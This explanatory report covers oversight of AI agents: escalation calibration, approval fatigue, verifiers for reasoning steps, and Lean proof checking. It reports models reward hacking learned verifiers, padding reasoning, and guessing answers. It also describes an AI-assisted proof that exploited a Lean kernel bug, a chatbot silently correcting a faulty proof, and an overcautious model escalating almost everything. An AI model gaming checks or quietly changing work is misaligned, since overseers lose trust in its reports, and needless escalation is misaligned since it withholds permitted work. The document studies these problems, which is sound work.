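*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan or whether readers would call a comment toxic. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers also told the models how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases, to see how much accuracy each model required before acting.

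The stated accuracy at which a model escalated half the time varied widely between models. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, and 56% and 81% for two Qwen models. Llama 3.3 70B was so cautious that its fitted threshold was above 100%. A company that replaces one model with another could therefore unintentionally change how much human oversight its system gets.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy information and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it still escalated. These estimates averaged 76% to 97%, depending on the model, while actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was almost right, but only because its estimates were far too low for loans and far too high for toxic comments.

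The researchers then told the models that a wrong decision was four times as bad as escalating, so they should act only when their accuracy was above 75%. With this instruction and more reasoning, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. A small Qwen model did even better after training. It learned to calculate the expected loss explicitly and chose correctly every time, even on a type of task it had not trained on. But when the researchers withheld the stated accuracy, the model made up a figure and its score fell to about 84%, because it had not learned to estimate the probability of error reliably.

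These were mostly small or older models, and stronger ones may be better calibrated. But calibration is harder for agents' actions because one bad action can do so much damage. At a threshold of 0.4%, an agent has to distinguish a 0.3% risk from a 3% one. Confirming with 95% confidence that its error rate on a group of steps is below 0.4% would take about 750 such steps without an error.

Developers can base the estimate on the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer rather than on the confidence it states. *LoMASA* (2026), which describes an assistant for preparing sales quotes, takes this approach and notes that the confidence models express in words tends to be too high. It corrects the probabilities and chooses thresholds for a target error rate. A person handles the cases that remain uncertain.

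Even a calibrated probability depends on agreement about what counts as an error. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer marked 87 as safe, and the "cautious" one marked 45. Human reviewers might differ less, but a guard trained to match one person's idea of risk would still send another person too many or too few actions to check.

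A second model cannot reliably decide which steps to escalate to a person if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose half of the agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, and the checker catches 90% of the rest. It then catches 45% of all errors. Adding a second checker with the same misunderstanding raises this only to 49.5%, whereas two checkers that each caught 90% of all errors, with mistakes independent of each other and of the agent's, would catch 99%. The agent and both checkers would also be confident about the steps affected by the shared misunderstanding, which are the ones that most need a human check.

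Human reviewers share some of these blind spots, as the testers did with Anthropic's classifier. People therefore need to check a small random sample of the steps that no automatic checker has flagged. If they check 300 and find no errors, the error rate among unflagged steps is probably below 1%, as long as the reviewers would have noticed any errors. Checking this sample is also a practical way to find out whether the agent and its checker are making the same mistakes.

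### How people set oversight in practice

Users tend to drop manual approvals as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, new users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had completed roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

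These users seem to be replacing advance approval with intervention when something looks wrong. Anthropic describes the shift as a gradual accumulation of trust, but notes that users had to approve each action by default at the time. Some may have needed a while to set the product up as they wanted. Intervention works only if somebody is watching at the right moment, and it may come too late for a step that can't be undone.

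Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. As of June 2026, 43% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

The prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not give users enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In the escalation rule, *h* is close to zero for such a prompt, so it is hardly worth showing.

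Automatic checks can greatly reduce the number of questions a person has to answer. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its approval classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the agent can often find another way to continue. Only about 7% of chats that use the classifier are interrupted even once. The interruption rate doesn't measure how many bad actions get through.

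Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that users made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten agent actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction for users who knew the subject well, compared with five for novices. Letting the agent do more per instruction may be reasonable for knowledgeable users if they give clearer instructions and recognise a bad result more easily.

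This division of labour suggests that people should approve plans more often than individual commands. The main ways of using their attention have different weaknesses:

| What a person approves | Best at stopping | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | A harmful action before it happens | A poor approach made up of harmless-looking steps |
| The plan | A misunderstanding of the request | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
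| The finished work | Mistakes that show in the result | Harm already done, or defects buried in a large change |

Approving 100 steps at ten seconds each takes about 17 minutes. In that time, a reviewer could read a plan carefully and then look through a modest code change, which is probably a better use of the time when the work is easy to undo. A dangerous command still needs its own check.

Reviews of finished work can become routine too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed pull requests from coding agents. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's work and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. Better code could explain some of this, but the effort reviewers put into their comments suggested that habit played a larger part than well-founded trust. The paper recommends rotating reviewers and having a second person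 check a sample when one reviewer has approved many requests in a row.

Anthropic's staff get far more output from AI agents than they can review. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that managing agents rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions, and that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. The 22% is a share of sessions, not of working hours.

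The company describes human attention as the bottleneck. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This criticism is fair, because an idle agent does little harm unless the work is urgent, and approving its steps faster just to keep it running could easily do more harm than the wait.

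Some engineers now vary their oversight with the stakes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use Anthropic's approval classifier. The examples come from Anthropic, which sells the classifier, so they are likely to be favourable. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed. He once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he reads each review before it goes out.

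An engineer at the software company Gusto uses the classifier for most work but checks every tool call by hand when the agent touches live infrastructure. He weighs the time he saves against the mistakes the agent could plausibly make and how catastrophic they would be. This is close to the escalation rule, but he uses rough judgement instead of numbers.

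## Training models to judge reasoning steps

People cannot read everything that agents produce, so researchers train models, called verifiers, to check some of it. A verifier learns from examples of reasoning steps labeled good or bad. In the early studies, people labeled the steps. Researchers have since found several ways to automate the labeling, and some work much better than others.

### Learning from human labels

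Uesato and colleagues found bad steps in solutions with right answers, then tested whether a verifier could make such steps rarer. Annotators marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions. Every step before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels.

The researchers trained one verifier on these labels and another on final answers alone. For the second, they gave every step in a solution the same label, based on whether the final answer was right. A model trained to imitate human solutions wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers used the verifier's scores to choose one. Among solutions with right answers, the share containing a bad step fell from 11.4% to 3.5% with the verifier trained on step labels, and to 4.4% with the one trained on answers. Raters checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed,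 so the gap between 3.5% and 4.4% is too small to mean much.

The verifier trained on final answers seems to have learned to check steps anyway. It agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with labels based on the final answer only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

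Verifier scores can also help decide which answers to send to a human. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions on which its chosen solution scored lowest, its error rate fell from 14.1% on all questions to 2.7% on those it answered.

Human step labels had a clearer advantage when problems were harder and there were many more labels. Lightman and colleagues' dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels on solutions to MATH, a set of school competition problems. Annotators saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. Before joining the main phase, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

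In the main phase, annotators stopped at the first bad step. After an error, it is often unclear what counts as a correct step, because a later step can follow logically from a false one. Stopping there also meant that labeling steps took about as much work as judging a whole solution, because without a known answer a person has to find a mistake to know that the solution is wrong.

Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that the verifier gave to its steps. The table shows this calculation with invented probabilities for the problem of finding the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5, which comes from their labelling screen.

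| Step | Correct solution | Solution with a slip |
|---|---|---|
| Call the numerator x | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 5x = 6x − 14, or with the slip 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| x = 14, or with the slip x = 7 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.88 | 0.05 |

The product of the step scores estimates the chance that every step is correct, so one bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. It also penalises length. Twenty steps at 0.97 each give 0.54, which is lower than the 0.58 of a five-step solution with four steps at 0.99 and one doubtful step at 0.60. Using the lowest step score instead would favour the longer solution. Lightman and colleagues tried both methods, and the product worked better.

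Their verifier picked one solution per problem from as many as 1,860 candidates, and 78.2% of its picks on 500 held-out problems had the right answer. It beat both a verifier trained on final answers and a majority vote, which takes the most common answer, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. The researchers did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. The 78.2% counts only final answers, so some chosen solutions may have contained bad steps.

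Because annotators were expensive, Lightman and colleagues used the current verifier to score many solutions and sent annotators mainly those that scored highly but ended in a wrong answer. The verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, whereas solutions with obvious mistakes would add little to its training. They collected labels in ten rounds and retrained the verifier between rounds.

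In a simulation, a large verifier stood in for human annotators and labelled solutions to train smaller verifiers. Choosing mostly convincing wrong solutions made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random. The saving in human hours could be smaller, because a mistake that fools a verifier probably takes a person longer to find.

This way of choosing solutions also meant that annotators saw few cases of bad reasoning that reached a right answer, because only 13% of the solutions in the main phase ended in one. A step verifier is most needed in such cases, since checking the answer doesn't reveal the bad reasoning.

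### Labels from known answers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with rollouts. To label a step, a model continues the solution from that step *N* times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The soft label is the fraction that match:

label = (rollouts that reach the known answer) / *N*

A step can also get a hard label, which is 1 if at least one rollout reaches the answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained their verifier on hard labels from eight rollouts, and produced about 440,000 labelled solutions. People no longer judged any steps, but each problem still needed a known answer.

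Both kinds of label measure whether a step can lead to the right answer, not whether the step itself is right. Suppose a problem asks for the total price of four pens at $3 each and two notebooks at $5 each, which is $22. A solution begins "Four pens cost $14." In three of eight rollouts from this step, the model adds $10 for the notebooks and answers $24. In the other five, it recalculates the price of the pens and answers $22. The false step gets a soft label of 5/8 and a hard label of 1, although an annotator would have rejected it immediately.

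Extra rollouts make hard labels more likely to mark a wrong step as correct. If a continuation repairs the mistake one time in five, at least one of four rollouts will do so 59% of the time, and at least one of eight will do so 83% of the time. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand to check the automatic labels. With four rollouts, 86% of the hard labels were correct, but accuracy fell as they added more. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones with extra rollouts, although verifiers trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well.

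Good steps can also be labeled wrong. On a hard problem, a sound opening step might lead to the right answer only one time in ten. All eight rollouts from that step would then fail 43% of the time, and the step would count as wrong.

Even so, verifiers trained on these labels picked correct answers more often than majority voting or verifiers trained on final answers, and on MATH they also beat a verifier trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage over PRM800K to having four times as much data, and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4, which wrote differently from the open models in their tests.

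Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, suggest a less flattering explanation. They trained verifiers of the same size on labels from three different sources: rollouts, a larger language model that read each step, and people. They measured how often each verifier picked a right answer from eight candidates, and also tested it on *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of 3,400 solutions in which a verifier must find the first wrong step or say that there is none.

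| Source of the step labels | Right answers when picking from eight | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (860,000 solutions) | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A larger model's judgement (the same solutions) | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (264,000 examples from PRM800K) | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, and drops sharply if either is low. Of the three verifiers, the one trained on human labels ranked first on ProcessBench and last at picking answers, while the one trained on rollout labels ranked last on ProcessBench and first at picking answers. The differences at picking answers were small, and a majority vote beat all three verifiers with 66.2%.

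The picking test gives credit for any right answer, so it penalizes a verifier for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of right-answer solutions to primary-school problems contain a bad step, rising to 51.8% for the hardest olympiad problems. *Math-Shepherd*'s comparison with PRM800K used this kind of test, so it was not good evidence that rollouts label steps better than people do.

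Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step in each solution got the lowest score. For four of the public verifiers they examined, it was the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of cases. Although these verifiers scored every step, they were partly just judging the answer.

Combining two imperfect sources of labels helped a lot. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if rollouts and the larger model agreed on where the first mistake was. This filter removed about 60% of the data, and a verifier trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the larger model's labels. Their final verifier, trained with the same filter, scored 73.5, and a much larger version scored 78.3. Both beat the verifier trained on human labels, although no person had labelled a step for them. Rollouts and a model judge tend to go wrong for different reasons,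 which probably explains why agreement between them is informative.

Machine labels are not always this good. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a verifier trained on machine-made "pseudo-labels" scored very low on ProcessBench. The paper concludes that step annotations are still particularly important for finding exactly where a solution goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues' verifier, which had far more step annotations, achieved the best overall result in the paper's comparison.

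### Doing without rollouts or answers

Rollouts are slow because a model has to finish every solution many times from every step. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) avoids rollouts with a method called CPMI, which measures how much a step changes the probability that a model gives to the known answer. A step's score is the increase in the log-probability of the right answer minus the average increase for several plausible wrong ones.

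Suppose that before a step, the model assigns a probability of 0.2 each to the right answer and one wrong answer. After the step, it assigns 0.4 to the right answer and 0.1 to the wrong one. The step's score is ln(0.4/0.2) − ln(0.1/0.2), or about 1.39. A step that changes neither probability scores zero.

This took 16% of the time rollouts needed, and the model generated only 2% as much text. On ProcessBench, the resulting verifier averaged 34.6, compared with 27.7 for one trained on rollout labels for the same solutions. Using rollouts for the opening step, where the model's probabilities are least informative, raised the average to 36.8. These scores are well below Zhang and colleagues' best, but the verifier was smaller and trained on only 80,000 solutions.

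When Lee and colleagues dropped the comparison with wrong answers and rewarded only the rise in the right answer's probability, the ProcessBench score fell by more than half. CPMI still needs known answers. It also measures progress towards an answer, so a step that guessed the right number would presumably score very well.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a verifier, uPRM, without step labels or answers. The training signal is an ordinary language model's estimate of which steps look right. To get this estimate, they put a plus sign after each step up to some point and a minus sign after the next, then read off the probability the model assigns to those signs.

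Take a three-step solution in which the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after step 1, 0.4 after step 2 and 0.7 after step 3. The four possibilities work out as follows:

- first error at step 1: 0.1
- first error at step 2: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54
- first error at step 3: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.11
- no error: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.25

The model's best guess is that step 2 is wrong. Single guesses like this are fairly poor, so Gadetsky and colleagues place several marked solutions in a row, with the earlier ones serving as worked examples for the later ones. They then train uPRM to choose marks that the model scores as plausible together. They had to add a correction because the model gave very high scores to sets of marks that put the first error at the same step in every solution.

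On average, uPRM scored about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same model judging solutions one at a time. It was about as good as verifiers trained on human or answer-based labels at picking from eight candidate answers. Gadetsky and colleagues argue that a verifier can be useful without locating errors precisely. That may be true for picking answers or for training, but someone who has to approve or reject a particular step needs to know where the error is.

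uPRM still involves some human judgement. Gadetsky and colleagues trained it on the solutions in PRM800K with the labels removed, but Lightman and colleagues had chosen most of those solutions using known answers and a verifier trained on human labels. The mix of convincing mistakes in the data therefore reflects that selection. It would be useful to know how well uPRM does with solutions that nobody has selected.

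### Verifiers that reason before they judge

Most of these verifiers read a step and output a number. A *generative verifier* first writes out an analysis, in which it can redo a calculation or look for a counterexample, and gives its verdict at the end. This takes more computation but can be much more accurate. Zhang and colleagues asked o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, to check the ProcessBench solutions, and its average score was 87.9. On the hardest problems, it found the first mistake in 74.8% of flawed solutions and accepted 91.7% of sound ones. Their own largest verifier scored 64.8% and 78.8%.

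In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a generative verifier for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. The verifier lists the problems it finds and then scores the whole proof: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from small errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. It doesn't score each step separately, but a reader can use the list of problems to see where to look.

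Mathematical experts scored a sample of model-written proofs to provide the first training data. The verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to the expert's. But for a flawed proof, it could earn full reward by giving the right score and inventing a reason for it. Shao and colleagues therefore asked experts to grade some of the verifier's analyses, and used the grades to train a *meta-verifier*, a second model that checks whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so inventing a problem lowered the reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier made those quality ratings, so they are weaker evidence than ratings from experts would be.

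The team used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs and then assesses them. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment made up 24%. The model therefore received a higher reward for admitting a mistake than for hiding it, and a higher one still for fixing it. A worthless proof that the model called perfect received 0, the same proof with its flaws accurately described received 0.24, and a perfect proof correctly assessed as perfect received 1.

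As the proofs improved, experts needed longer to find the remaining mistakes. The researchers then automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a problem, also several times, and a majority decides whether the problem is real.
3. If enough of the confirmed analyses give the proof its lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no reported problem holds up, the proof gets a 1.
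4. The team discards the unclear cases or sends them to experts.

This process completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. The paper reports that the automated labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Like human graders who review flagged errors, the meta-verifier checks reported problems, which is easier than finding them.

The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult American undergraduate competition, with experts marking its proofs. It wrote many proofs for each problem, checked each one 64 times and revised them. The proofs that fully solved a problem passed all 64 checks. Repeated checks work well against mistakes that the model detects only some of the time. If each check has a one in ten chance of finding a flaw, independently of the others, the flaw survives 64 checks about 0.1% of the time. But repeated checks don't help with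 flaws that the model cannot detect, and here the same model wrote and checked the proofs.

These methods have moved human effort away from labelling steps, but most still depend on people for something:

| Method | What produces the label | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Annotators | Every step label, and known answers |
| *Math-Shepherd* | Rollouts | Known answers |
| Zhang and colleagues' filter | Agreement between rollouts and a model judge | Known answers and instructions for the judge |
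| CPMI | Changes in the probability of each answer | Known answers |
| uPRM | A model's probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" | Problems, and a decision about which solutions to train on |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Analyses confirmed by a meta-verifier | Scoring rules, expert scores in the early rounds, and quality checks |

Getting a known answer takes much less work than labeling each step, but many tasks don't have one. A formal proof checker can supply labels without human labelers or known answers, once someone has stated the problem in the checker's formal language.

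### Errors that verifiers miss

Verifiers have the most trouble with bad reasoning that ends in a right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested public verifiers on the ProcessBench solutions of this kind. A verifier trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels found the bad step in 3.8% of them on average, and one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. Their own verifiers found it in 53.9% and 58.1%. Rollout labels can hardly teach a verifier to reject these steps, because the steps have already led to the right answer.

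ProcessBench is also becoming dated because its solutions come from models of 2024 and earlier, and stronger models make fewer and subtler mistakes. *Hard2Verify* (2025) is a harder benchmark, with open-ended problems from recent mathematical olympiads and solutions by the most capable models of the time. The model being tested judges the individual steps, and a step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake or depends on an earlier mistake.

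This rule requires a verifier to tell which later steps depend on a mistake, but most of the training data here has no examples of this because the labels stop at the first mistake. If step 3 of a proof is wrong, step 7 may depend on it or may be part of a separate argument that is still valid. Knowing which later steps are still valid could save a great deal of work for a person repairing a long proof or program.

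### When a model learns to please its verifier

A verifier can do well on a benchmark and still fail once a model optimises against it. This happens even when the verifier only picks from a list of candidate solutions. Suppose one wrong solution in 500 has some feature that earns it a near-perfect score. The chance that at least one has the feature is 1.6% among eight wrong candidates and 40% among 256. In the *Math-Shepherd* experiments, large verifiers picked better answers as the number of candidates grew, while small verifiers picked worse ones.

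Training puts much stronger pressure on the verifier. In *reinforcement learning*, a model's solutions are scored, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds that scored well. If a flaw in the verifier rewards some kind of bad solution, the model only has to produce that kind by chance a few times before it begins to do so regularly.

The way step scores are combined can create a flaw that the model exploits, even when each score is accurate. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, five good steps at 0.9 total 4.5. Adding twenty trivial but true steps at 0.99 raises the total to 24.3, so the model learns to pad its reasoning. Jie Cheng and colleagues (2025) avoided this by basing the reward on the weakest step, which padding cannot improve. They still argued that a model will eventually exploit a learned step verifier if that is its only source of reward, and recommended also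 checking final answers on some problems.

Gadetsky and colleagues used Cheng's method to compare uPRM with an otherwise identical model trained on PRM800K's human labels. When the model trained on human labels supplied the reward, training collapsed in fewer than 50 rounds for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and after several hundred for a smaller one. Both models completed training with uPRM and showed no sign of exploiting it, and the smaller one was about four percentage points more accurate than when training rewarded only right answers. A third, general-purpose model learned to exploit both uPRM and the model trained on human labels.

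The researchers haven't established why uPRM held up better. This is surprising because less human input would normally seem to make a verifier easier to fool. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey of the field, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence. One experiment with three fairly small models is not enough to overturn that conclusion, but it shows that accurate human labels don't by themselves make a verifier safe to train against.

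DeepSeek dropped process reward models from R1 partly because steps are hard to define. Another reason, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, was that the company considered reward hacking inevitable with a learned step verifier and would have had to build a process to retrain the verifier to keep ahead of it. *DeepSeek-R1* shows the same problem with a different learned reward, one for helpful answers. As training went on, that reward kept rising while the model's results on competitive programming problems got worse.

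Rewarding only final answers avoids the need for a learned verifier, but it may encourage models to guess. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that reach correct answers to difficult science questions by guessing a result and checking that it fits, without deriving it. The paper conjectures that answer-only rewards encourage this, since a correct guess receives the same reward as a derivation, and suggests penalising bad reasoning during training. That would again require a verifier that stays reliable when models are trained against it.

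DeepSeek returned to learned verifiers in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, released ten months after R1. The verifier scored whole proofs, which avoided the problem of defining a step, but it had to be retrained. In each round, the researchers trained it on new proofs that had been hard to judge before using it to train the proof writer. Retraining can help the verifier detect new ways of fooling it, as long as a person or an automated check notices them.

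Even with retraining, both models could still drift in the same direction. Yang and colleagues warn that models and their evaluators can adapt to each other while performance by any independent measure stalls or declines. A developer therefore needs to keep some problems out of the training loop and have experts or a formal checker judge the solutions. If the verifier's scores keep rising but the scores on those problems don't, the model is probably learning to exploit the verifier.

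## Checking steps by formal proof and by program

A learned verifier only estimates whether a step is sound, and a model can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. For some steps, a developer can instead use a program that applies fixed rules. The strictest programs of this kind are *proof assistants*, which accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows logically from what came before. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular one among mathematicians.

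### How Lean checks a proof

Lean needs both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. The theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even looks like this:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ j, a + b = 2 * j
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers and ∃ for "there exists". If *a* is twice some number *k*, and *b* is twice some number *m*, then *a* + *b* is twice some number *j*. The proof has three steps:

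| Step in words | Step in Lean | What Lean has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *a* is even, so *a* = 2*k* for some *k* | `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha` | The fact *a* = 2*k* |
| *b* is even, so *b* = 2*m* for some *m* | `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb` | The fact *b* = 2*m* |
| So *a* + *b* = 2(*k* + *m*), which is even | `exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩` | Nothing left to prove |

The last line gives *k* + *m* as the number *j*. Lean then requires a proof that *a* + *b* = 2(*k* + *m*), and `omega`, a routine for whole-number arithmetic, proves it from the two known facts. If the line had given *k* + *m* + 1, the equation would be false, `omega` would fail, and Lean would report an error at that line.

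Routines like this one are complicated and may contain bugs, but nobody has to trust them, because they produce a detailed derivation that a much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks rule by rule. De Moura (2026) pointed out in *Lean*, a talk about the system, that people can also export a proof and check it with a separate program.

Writing proofs in this form used to be far too slow for supervising AI. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, at 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. AI systems can now translate proofs into this form. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its system had written in 11 days. At one line per second, a person would need 150 days without sleep to read its 13 million lines, but with Lean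 they can skip the proof and read only the statement.

### What a person still has to read

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the statement. Someone still has to check that the statement and definitions match what the author meant.

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. This fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

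That mistake would show up as soon as someone tried to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the statement can still be proved. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a deliberate example. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact sum with a subtraction that has to equal zero. In Lean's natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the altered statement for 20 and for every other even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six kernel checks. Rewarding a model whenever Lean accepts a proof would encourage this kind of mistake if the model also writes the formal statements.

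Just reading the statement can be a lot of work. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof is good evidence that the definitions leave no group out, because the theorem would be false if they did. It is weaker evidence that they let nothing extra in, because if the theorem states only that every finite simple group is on a list, extra entries on the list make it easier to prove.

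### The papers OpenAI posted

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model, and about 45% of them came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had been formalised, according to the Xena Project.

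Lean would very probably have caught the error, since a wrong sign leaves an equation that doesn't hold. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the formalised papers are more reliable. They all came from a single error, and 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so an error in a randomly chosen paper would more likely than not have been in one of those.

The code can also prove less than the paper claims. Xena Project counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything. A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space with the topology of a four-dimensional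 sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof for one such space, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying papers also claim that there are infinitely many such spaces.

People can overstate what a formal proof shows even without commercial pressure. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, the owner of a personal website reviewed 26 Lean files behind the site's "machine-checked" results. Six kernels accepted all the files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

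The review followed Xena Project's four questions for anyone relying on a Lean proof, which are whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. Programs can check the last three, although compiling may need a large computer. Xena Project reports running out of memory on the Fermat proof and having to borrow a 96-core machine from Anthropic. Checking that the formal statement matches the claim still requires someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

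### When the checker has a bug

The last question on the list became more pressing in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how another user reduced the trick to a short proof of "false", from which any statement can be proved. The developers posted a fix an hour after that user reported it.

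A week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, had also accepted the proof, because an unrelated bug let through the part that Lean's kernel had failed to inspect. Kumar believed this was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had read a public report of the nanoda bug.

Two independent checkers are very unlikely to fail on the same proof by accident, but they protect less against a model that searches for a flawed proof both will accept. Still, the fault in Lean could be reached only by sending a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the usual checks. The developers could also find the exact fault and remove it for good, which retraining a learned verifier does not guarantee.

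### A correct theorem with a faulty written proof

An AI system can turn a faulty argument into a valid formal proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the true value is 1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it corrected the factors to (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1) without saying so and returned a valid proof. The theorem was true, but anyone who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the written steps would have accepted a false one.

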